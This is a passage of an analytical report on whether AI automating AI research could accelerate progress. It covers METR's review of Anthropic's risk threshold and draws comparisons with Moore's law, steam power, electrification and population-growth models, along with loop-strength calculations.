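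METR told Anthropic's readers in November that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

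The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company sets out what precautions it will take as its models improve. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research.
- The acceleration is plausibly the result of AI automating research, rather than of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

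According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches this point.

The word "fastest" makes the first condition stricter than METR's comparison, which uses a period that may have been unusually slow. "Expects" and "plausibly" make the threshold much easier to reach, because Anthropic does not have to wait for a year of data or prove what caused the acceleration. This is sensible for a warning, since the data may come too late.

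In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

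Anthropic accepted the consequences of the threshold without accepting that its current models had doubled the pace of research. The statement is good evidence of what the company expects but adds little to METR's measurement of what has already happened. Under this approach, two laboratories with identical records could report differently because one is more optimistic about its next model.

### Signs visible from outside

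Some signs of acceleration, such as revenue, do not depend on a company's private records, although revenue reflects prices and marketing as well as capability. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

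Combined growth can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. In an invented example, one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The best score across all AI companies can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving laboratory takes the lead, which is why METR's study of a single company is useful.

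Results in mathematics are another sign visible from outside the laboratory. Rodriguez cites a problem that had been unsolved for 87 years before AI helped to settle it. Other people can check a proof, so the result fits METR's finding that AI has improved quickly on well-specified tasks. However, a single success is not enough to measure the rate of progress.

Counting solved problems would give a rate, but the count can jump even when capability rises steadily. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve on some capability index, with a mean of 170 points and a standard deviation of 10, and AI improves by 15 points a year. At 150 points it can solve 2 of the problems, a year later 31, and a year after that 84. The count rises fastest as AI passes the level where most of the problems lie.

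The number of solutions also depends on how much compute companies use on famous problems and when they decide to try them. A laboratory could have a capable model for months before trying it on mathematics, and the same model could produce more proofs with ten times as much compute.

Solved problems show what finished models can do, but a feedback loop also requires that the models' work improve later models, and proving a theorem does not by itself do that. Measuring the loop would require records of which improvements in a new model came from AI, how much they raised its capability, and how much more the new model contributed to research than the previous one.

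## Comparing the loop with the chip industry

Chips are the nearest precedent for a technology that helps build its own successor. Engineers design each generation of processors on computers that contain the last one. The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. This loop ran for decades without runaway acceleration, so people often cite it as evidence that AI progress will stay steady too.

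### How computers came to design computers

*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes the loop from inside the company. Intel released its 386 processor in 1985, the 486 in 1989 and the Pentium in 1993. Its engineers wanted to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines, and had moved fully to such workstations by the time of the Pentium.

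Faster machines would have helped little without better design software. In the 1970s, Intel's engineers did most of their design work with pencil and paper. Lattin (1979) warned in *VLSI Design Methodology* that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years to lay out with the methods of the time, and another 60 to debug. At that rate, the 486, with 1.2 million transistors, would have taken 1,440 person-years to lay out and debug. Intel designed it with about 100 people in roughly three years. Part of the saving came from the chip's built-in memory, which repeats one simple pattern, and much of the rest came from software.

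The most important program turned a written description of what a circuit should do into a finished layout. Previously, people translated the description into circuit diagrams by hand and then drew the layout. Once software did this for the 486's control circuits, the main bottleneck for the Pentium was the data-processing circuits, which people still drew by hand. Checking designs also became a lasting bottleneck, and simulations that test whether a processor works correctly still took more than 80% of the computing resources when Gelsinger and colleagues wrote their history.

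The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2001 Design* (2001) estimates that designing a chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design technology since 1993. This 23-fold saving is hypothetical, because few companies would have attempted that chip with the older methods.

### The dispute over Intel's engineers

In 2008 Tim Tyler, a regular critic of Yudkowsky's essays, argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with the example of a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. The bond raises his income once, but his income doesn't compound unless he reinvests the interest. Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a loop compounds by imagining a windfall and asking how much faster the system would then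 grow.

Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers ten years older, from 1998, or ten years newer, from 2018. The newer machines would come in sealed boxes so that the engineers couldn't learn how to build them. He took Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, and guessed that the doubling time would lengthen to 19 months with the older machines or shorten to 17 with the newer ones. He admitted that he had never worked at Intel and invited corrections.

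Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were software running on Intel's chips. Chips 64 times as fast would make the engineers 64 times as fast, and each doubling of speed would take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model. He called this scenario unrealistic. It also requires factories, robots and customers to speed up along with the engineers.

One commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky thought Intel could link many old machines together. Jed, who had worked on manufacturing processes at Intel, commented that software for such clusters was hard to write and that more computing power sped up progress almost in proportion. For example, better simulations let engineers leave smaller safety margins, which makes chips faster. Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations.

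However, Jed's longer answer partly supports Yudkowsky. With computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete design cycles hundreds of times as fast. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving that process takes physical experiments, many of which would not go any faster. Jed therefore expected more radical designs, but cautiously assumed no gain in the manufacturing process.

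Intel's engineers depend on computers to design chips. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) counted 64,000 servers for chip design and reported that the design groups had 80% of the company's servers. In *Moore's Law* (2016), two Intel engineers, Stettler and Krishnapura, reported that this computing capacity had grown 46-fold since 2004. They wrote that without supercomputers, "living up to Moore's Law would become impossible".

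One of their examples is a simulation of a future transistor that would take a single processor core nearly 15 years. A cluster of 20,000 cores finishes it in about a day, roughly 5,000 times as fast. So Yudkowsky was right that many slow processors can sometimes replace a fast one, although the cluster loses about three-quarters of its theoretical speed.

### A necessary input need not speed things up

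Both sides of the dispute can be right, because an input can be indispensable even if improving it helps very little. Suppose a chip project takes 24 months, and engineers spend 4 of them waiting for computers and 20 on everything else. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, computers will be about 100 times as fast after ten years.

| Computers | Months of waiting | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|
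| 100 times slower | 400 | 35 years |
| Half as fast | 8 | 28 months |
| Unchanged | 4 | 24 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 22 months |
| 100 times as fast | 0.04 | 20 months |

Taking away ten years of progress in computers severely slows this project, while adding ten years makes it only 1.2 times as fast. Real engineers with old computers would buy more of them and simplify their designs, so the loss would be smaller than in the table. But a project's dependence on computers doesn't show that better ones would speed it up.

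Intel's spending offers a rough check. If a company spends sensibly, an input's share of the budget approximates its elasticity. Intel has said it spends about $4 on design-software licences for every $1 on servers. Servers are therefore about a fifth of the two combined, and a smaller share of a research budget that also includes salaries. This suggests that 1% more server capacity increases research output by well under 0.2%, although better servers may also make the software more useful.

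Chips also became more complex, so much of the gain in computing went to keeping up the old pace rather than raising it. By Stettler and Krishnapura's figures, the number of transistors in a processor grew ninefold while Intel's computing capacity for design grew 46-fold. Intel thus had about five times as much computing per transistor, though it may also have been designing more chips. Intel's *High-Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (2010) says that the computation needed for one of the last design steps grows exponentially with each generation.

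### What Moore's law cost in researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind Moore's law by adding up spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, effort grew 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while chip density grew at a steady 35% a year. Under other ways of counting the relevant research, effort grew between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Dividing the two growth rates gives an apparent return to research of about 5. Forethought reports a similar figure for computing power per dollar, which doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research. Both returns are far above the estimates of 1.0 to 2.1 for AI software. For the loop to be strong, though, better chips must also add to research effort.

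Suppose chips that are 1% better make researchers φ% more productive. Effective research effort then grows faster than the number of researchers, and steady growth requires

g_A = (λ/β) · (g_R + φ · g_A)

Here g_A is the growth rate of chip density and g_R is the growth rate of the measured effort. The measure counts cheaper computers at what they cost, so it leaves out the extra work they can do. Rearranging gives

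g_A = (λ/β) · g_R / (1 − S), where S = φ · λ/β

S is the loop strength. If S had been 1 or more, growing effort would have made progress accelerate. Density instead grew at a steady rate while effort rose 18-fold, so S was below 1 and the loop needed more researchers to keep going.

The apparent return of 5 equals (λ/β)/(1 − S), so it includes whatever help the researchers got from better chips. The table separates that help from the rest of the return, assuming that λ is 1 and that computing power grows in proportion to density. Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months instead of 18 implies a φ of about 0.012.

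| Research gain from 1% better chips (φ) | Loop strength | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012% (Yudkowsky's guess) | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| 0.2% | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| 1% (gain in proportion) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The estimated return to chip research depends on the answer to the Intel thought experiment. If better computers barely helped, the return was very high. If they helped in proportion, as Jed first suggested, the return was below 1 and the loop accounted for most of the progress. In either case, the loop could not have kept up the pace without growing research effort. On the same assumptions, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density growth would have fallen from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and density would then have taken almost eight years to double.

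The steady pace may have been partly deliberate, since Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treated the doubling of density as a target. But if the loop had been above the threshold, companies could have met that target with less and less research effort.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the claim that ideas became harder to find. It argues that the 26th doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, so we should expect it to take more researchers. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't change the calculation, because the threshold depends on percentage growth.

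### Learning curves

Chip sales pay for much of the industry's research, so some of the growing research effort was part of a wider loop. Cheaper chips attract more buyers, whose money pays for research and factories. Making more chips also gives companies practice, which can lower costs further.

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a simple rule for the effect of practice, now called Wright's law. Each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

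cost = c · X^(−w)

X is total past production and c is a constant. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, w is 0.32. If prices follow costs and a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%, the rate of production is proportional to X^(wε), and production accelerates towards infinity when wε is greater than 1. For this to happen with a w of 0.32, a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by more than 3.1%. If it raised them by only 2%, the percentage growth of total production would slow unless demand also grew for other reasons, such as rising incomes.

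Wright's law usually fits past data well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly better than a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year regardless of production.

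The two rules are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If total production doubles every year and costs fall by 20% a year, practice could explain the whole decline, but so could research that would have happened anyway. Lower costs can also increase production, because a product that gets cheaper for some unrelated reason sells more. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also raises the possibility that high production signals profits and so attracts more effort to improve the technology.

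One way round the problem is to study the Second World War, when governments bought weapons for military reasons rather than because they had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that production experience and outside technical progress contributed about equally to falling costs. If the same were true of the invented product above, w would be only 0.16, and a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by more than 6.2% for production to accelerate.

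Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, used changes in military strategy as an instrument for aircraft demand. Higher demand raised productivity, but mainly in plants that were already close to full capacity. Those plants improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Some of what looks like learning from experience may therefore be a response to pressure, which could fade once capacity catches up with demand. Wartime factories differ from chip companies, so these results are better evidence about how to interpret learning curves than about the strength of the chip loop.

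### How the chip loop differs from the AI software loop

The four questions from the start of the report have quite different answers for the two loops.

| | Chips | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Loop strength | Below 1 while people did the research | Uncertain, and likely to rise as AI does more of the research |
| Generation time | About four years between Intel's major processors | Often months for a main training run, minutes for changes to an agent's tools |
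| Main bottlenecks | Manufacturing, factories and checking designs | Experimental compute, human review and tasks that resist automation |
| Who can interrupt it | Chip designers, manufacturers, equipment makers and their governments | Mainly the company running it, and governments that know about it |

Factories make the chip loop slow and expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost would grow 32-fold over 20 years. A company must commit this money years before the new chips can help design the next generation, and investors can stop funding the loop at each new factory. The supply chain also spans several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so no single company controls the whole loop.

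Once a laboratory has found a better way to run its models, it can copy the new code to all its suitable chips within hours, whereas a better chip design only helps once a factory has made new chips. Better training methods have to wait for the next training run, though, and extra copies of a model still need chips to run on.

A more important difference is that AI may replace the researcher as well as the tool. Intel's design software also took over whole jobs, but people moved to the work it could not do. Gelsinger and colleagues note that logic designers became, in effect, programmers. People also had to invent each new tool. An AI that could do all of this work would also take over the next bottleneck, and better chips would run more of these AI researchers. In the equation above, φ would rise towards 1.

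The history of Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that an automated loop would stay steady. If better computers contributed little to past chip research, the return to that research was well above 1, and replacing the researchers with AI could push the chip loop past the threshold. Forethought expects the return to fall if AI replaces only the intellectual work and people still run the physical experiments. It also estimates that chips can improve about 100-fold with today's basic technology, and about a million-fold before they reach a physical limit on energy efficiency.

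AI currently plays a much smaller role in chip design. AlphaEvolve, for example, improves parts of Google's AI chips within a process that people direct. Forethought expects full automation to come later for chip research than for AI software, because specialists pass on much of their expertise in person and the tasks are more varied.

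## Comparing the loop with industrialisation and long-run growth

Feedback loops drove industries long before computer chips existed. In eighteenth-century Britain, steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and in the nineteenth century engineers used machine tools to make better ones. Over a far longer timescale, growing populations produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. People who expect AI to speed up growth cite such cases, and so do people who doubt it.

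### Engines that pumped their own fuel

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a coal-fired engine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, that pumped water out of a coal mine. Pumping let miners dig deeper, and the extra coal could fuel more engines. Flinn (1984), in *The History of the British Coal Industry*, puts Britain's coal output at about 3 million tons in 1700, 15 million in 1800 and 30 million in 1830.

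Allen (2009), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, reports that early steam engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the best engines of the nineteenth century burned about 2. But this improvement did little for the coal mines. At the early rate, each pound of coal could lift almost 150 pounds of water from a depth of 300 feet. If a mine had to remove ten tons of water for every ton of coal, its engine burned about 7% of the coal. Even an engine that needed no fuel would have left the owner only about 7% more coal to sell, so the loop through fuel was far below the threshold.

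Steam mattered more as a source of power for factories, railways and ships, which bought coal and so paid for new mines. That wider loop was slow because each industry had to adopt steam first, and many mills already had cheap water power. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution reached about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, well over a century after Newcomen's engine.

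### Machine tools that made machine tools

James Watt patented a much more efficient engine in 1769, but it needed a more accurate cylinder than existing tools could make. John Wilkinson solved the problem in the mid-1770s with a new boring machine. Such machine tools, which cut and shape metal, can also make parts for other machine tools. A lathe, for example, uses a long screw to guide its cutting edge, and errors in that screw reappear in the screws the lathe cuts. Engineers could correct a screw by hand, fit it to a new lathe and cut more accurate screws.

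*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) found that much of the American industry's progress came from solving its customers' problems. Brown & Sharpe designed its universal milling machine in the 1860s to cut spiral grooves that a gun manufacturer had been filing into drills by hand. It could also cut gears and many other parts. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to shape metal precisely, so a solution for one industry soon helped the others.

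Machining's share of a tool's cost limited the loop. If machining accounts for 40% of the cost of a new machine tool, making machining 1% cheaper makes the next tool 0.4% cheaper. If each saving feeds into the next tool in the same way, the savings add up to only about 1.7%. Further progress needed new designs, skilled workers and new customers. Bottlenecks also moved. Around 1900, a new kind of steel let cutting edges work several times as fast, but existing machines were too weak to use it fully, so manufacturers had to redesign them.

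### Electric motors and the delay in adoption

Electrification is the best-known example of a technology that took decades to pay off. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They did not supply more than half until about 1920.

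In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so heavy machines had to stand close to the shafts, often in buildings several storeys high. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

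This meant redesigning or replacing the factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap buildings that still worked. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new factories. Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally rose by about 5 percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electrification to argue that AI will probably change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and they argue that different things limit the speed of each stage. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gain experience on real roads in small steps because mistakes could kill people.

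The main reply is that a loop inside a laboratory doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which daily life looks much as before while millions of AI researchers improve algorithms in a data centre. The laboratory invents and builds its own models, is the first to use them, and can put a new one to work without rebuilding anything.

The reply is convincing for software research but not for the whole economy. Even an AI laboratory has to reorganise its work, as Anthropic found when its engineers produced code faster than colleagues could review it. A laboratory also needs money for chips, which eventually has to come from customers or from investors who expect it to attract customers. Slow adoption could therefore leave the loop short of compute after a few years, but it is unlikely to stop a burst of progress that lasts months.

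### More people, more ideas

The longest-running loop in this comparison is the one between population and technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled it in two steps. First, a larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use an invention however many people there are. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. Second, for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until food was scarce again. Together these steps give

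population growth rate = g / (1−α) × population

Here g is research productivity per person, and 1−α is land's share of output. A population twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Solomonoff's model of computing speed follows the same pattern, and both models reach infinity in finite time.

Kremer's population figures broadly fit the equation. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached about 2% in the 1960s. In his main estimate, each additional billion people raised the growth rate by about half a percentage point.

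Kremer also found a natural experiment in the end of the ice age, when rising seas separated Europe, Asia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 the largest region had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. The five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which would have had a 1 in 120 chance of happening if area had no effect on technology. This suggests that area mattered, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and five is a small sample.

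### How richer families weakened the loop

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data. They predicted, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the curve failed. Population can grow only so fast because people take years to grow up and have children, which gives the loop a minimum generation time. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more pay for the time they spent raising a child. Better technology still raised output, but the extra output no longer produced a matching increase in inventors.

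Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains both the acceleration over the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. This matters for AI because the loop weakened due to how families responded to wealth, and would have weakened even if ideas had not become harder to find.

### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

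*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) described the same history as three successive modes of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry). Hanson found that each mode grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the previous one. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode could appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in days. The forecast extrapolates from only two transitions, and the pattern doesn't show what would cause a third.

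Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. When projected forward, the model reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047.

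Under the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That figure reflects only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

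Both models depend on very poor data. Hanson took his output series from Brad De Long, who estimated missing years from population growth, using a relationship that seemed to hold between about 1850 and 1950. The series is therefore not independent evidence for a link between population and growth. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He considers a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a long acceleration.

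Small errors in early population estimates can make an apparent acceleration in growth disappear. Kremer's source gives 170 million people in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which is growth of 0.061% a year. If the first figure should be 1.5 times as high, growth falls to 0.034%, below the average for the previous ten thousand years. A commenter on Garfinkel's post replied that discarding bad data also removes evidence against a smooth curve, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, a period for which the records are better.

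Garfinkel also notes that Kremer's model may not predict faster than exponential growth if recent data determine one of its parameters. The Jones equation makes this easy to check. When technology improves by 1%, the number of people the land can support rises by 1/(1−α)%, so the loop's strength is

(λ/β) / (1−α)

Kremer puts land's share at no more than about a third. A share of a third multiplies the return to research by three, so the estimates of 0.27 and 0.32 for the modern US economy give a loop strength of 0.8 or just under 1. But if land's share were a tenth, as Kremer suggests for a version of the model with capital, the strength would be about 3. So neither the population records nor modern research data can show whether the old loop was above the threshold.

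### Restoring the broken link

AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because a company can turn money into AI workers much faster than families can raise children. In the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones explained that living standards in the long run grow with the number of people looking for ideas. If AI can do that work, the number of researchers no longer depends on births.

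The same logic would apply to physical work done by robots. Doubling the number of factories without adding workers less than doubles output, but doubling both factories and robot workers should roughly double it. 80,000 Hours cites modelling by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year. If the robots and AI systems also produced new ideas, growth could accelerate further. The minimum generation time would then be the time needed to build a full set of mines, power stations, chip factories and robots.

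The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is used to model the software loop, expects the acceleration to be slow. He points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, computers and the internet arrived. Computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people's productivity has grown far less because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such tasks weak links because the least productive of them limits overall output.

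Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much weak links matter. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ again measures how easily one task can replace another. They consider 0.3 realistic.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
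|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of output) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

At a σ of 0.3, even infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would raise output only about 3.6-fold. These gains are one-time and exclude the effect of any new ideas that automated research would produce.

Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve at their historical pace across the private business sector. The loop has a strength of 0.95, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. This loop has a strength of 2.06, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even a loop at twice the threshold takes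 decades to explode because it starts from growth of about 4% a year and has to automate the weak links first.

The historical figures behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated and when, and they call this measurement heroic. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the first loop's strength would fall from about 1 to 0.6 under their approximate formula.

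A more important assumption for AI is that research is automated at the same pace as the rest of the economy. This rules out a laboratory automating its own work years before anyone automates nursing or construction. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come sooner and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics take time to change.

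Weak links are a strong reason to doubt that a software explosion would immediately show up in economic output, but a weaker reason to doubt the explosion itself, because AI research involves fewer kinds of work than a whole economy. The same mathematics still applies to AI research if experiments or human judgement remain essential.

### The four questions for the older loops

| | Steam and coal | Machine tools | Electric motors | Population and ideas |
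|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop strength | Far below 1 through fuel alone | Probably below 1 without new customers and designs | No good estimate, but US growth stayed near 2% | Possibly above 1 for much of history, lower once births fell |
| Generation time | Years to open a mine, decades between major engine designs | Years, since tools last a long time | About 40 years to reorganise factories | At least 15 to 20 years for a child to grow up |
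| Main bottlenecks | Demand for coal and adoption by other industries | Skilled workers, new uses and weak machine frames | Old buildings and knowledge of factory design | Food at first, later the number of births |
| Who could interrupt it | Mine owners, investors and holders of patents | Manufacturers, customers and governments that restricted exports | Factory owners and power companies | No single authority, though wars and epidemics did |

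The automated software loop differs from the older loops most in how long one cycle takes. Each older loop could run only as fast as people could build, learn or grow up, whereas an AI agent can change its own tools within minutes. The older cases are therefore much better evidence about which bottlenecks to look for than about how long an AI acceleration would last.

### The loops nobody remembers

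People who argue from history mostly choose famous loops, and loops usually become famous by taking off. Suppose 100 technologies could help improve themselves, and 20 of them take off. If historians write about 18 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, then 82% of the loops they write about took off, although the true share is 20%.

Sceptics select cases too. Electrification became a standard example because its benefits took so long to arrive, and a technology that spread within five years would not have puzzled economists in the same way. The steady 2% growth comes from the United States, which has stayed near the technological frontier. Sceptics rarely mention countries that grew steadily for a century and then fell behind.

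It would be fairer to choose the cases without regard to how they turned out. A researcher could list every technology that an industry used to make its own equipment in, say, 1900, then measure how many sped up their own improvement over the next 50 years. No such study appears to exist for industrial loops.

Kremer's separated regions come closer to a sample chosen without regard to outcome, because rising seas determined which regions were isolated. They include two cases that most accounts of progress omit. The Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, which their ancestors had, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

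## Combining the estimates into a forecast

To predict where the loop is heading, a forecaster has to multiply the separate estimates together, which compounds their errors. Cunningham and colleagues tried this with public data in September 2026 and concluded that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

### The threshold in index points

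Their loop strength is the product of the three terms introduced earlier. They set the return to research at 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they used Epoch AI's data, in which the ECI rises by 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). This figure applies to algorithms only if doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does.

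They had almost no evidence for the remaining term, the effect of capability on research effort. So they calculated how large it would have to be for the product to reach 1:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive. Gains of 15% per point compound to roughly a doubling over 4.5 points, so at the threshold each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort.

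To estimate how close AI was, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

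The comparison is rough because the staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. An average over 16 points also would not show any recent change. In notes for METR (2026), two members of the team called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

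### A doubled pace from a loop below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues stop at 9%, but their numbers also imply a loop strength and a speed. The arithmetic from here on is not in their paper. Multiplying the unrounded 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. If training compute is fixed while outside research effort grows steadily, progress in algorithms eventually settles at

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

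times the pace it would have without the loop. A 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56%, which leads to another of 0.32%, and all the gains add up to about 2.3%. If training compute also grows at a constant rate, the loop multiplies the overall pace of capability by the same 2.3.

A laboratory could therefore double its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, even if its feedback loop cannot sustain itself. If it stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would slow.

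Progress takes time to reach the faster pace. Suppose that the loop's strength went from 0 to 0.56 in February 2025, and that staff, experimental compute and training compute all kept tripling every year. By October 2026, progress would be 1.6 times as fast as before if λ is 0.5, and 2.1 times as fast if λ is 1. Both figures fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Inferring the loop strength from the pace is less safe, because it assumes that the pace has settled, which happens only if the loop strength is below the threshold of 1. A threefold pace implies a strength of 0.67 and a tenfold pace implies 0.9, but no pace, however fast, implies a strength above 1.

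### If uplift doubles between two models

The loop may have strengthened since early 2025. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If research effort really doubled as well, the loop strength over that period was

4.5 / (ECI points between the two models)

The loop was above the threshold if the models were less than about 4.5 points apart. A gap of three points would mean a loop strength of 1.5, and a gap of seven would mean 0.64.

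Anthropic has recently gained 29 points a year on its own index, and at that pace 4.5 points take about eight weeks. If points on the two indices are equivalent and the models were three months apart, the gap was about 7 points and the loop was still below the threshold. But a few weeks' difference in the dates could reverse that result, so this calculation should use the models' actual scores.

It also needs a better measure than the staff polls, which employees answered with little effort, according to Infobae.

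### Why uplift overstates research effort

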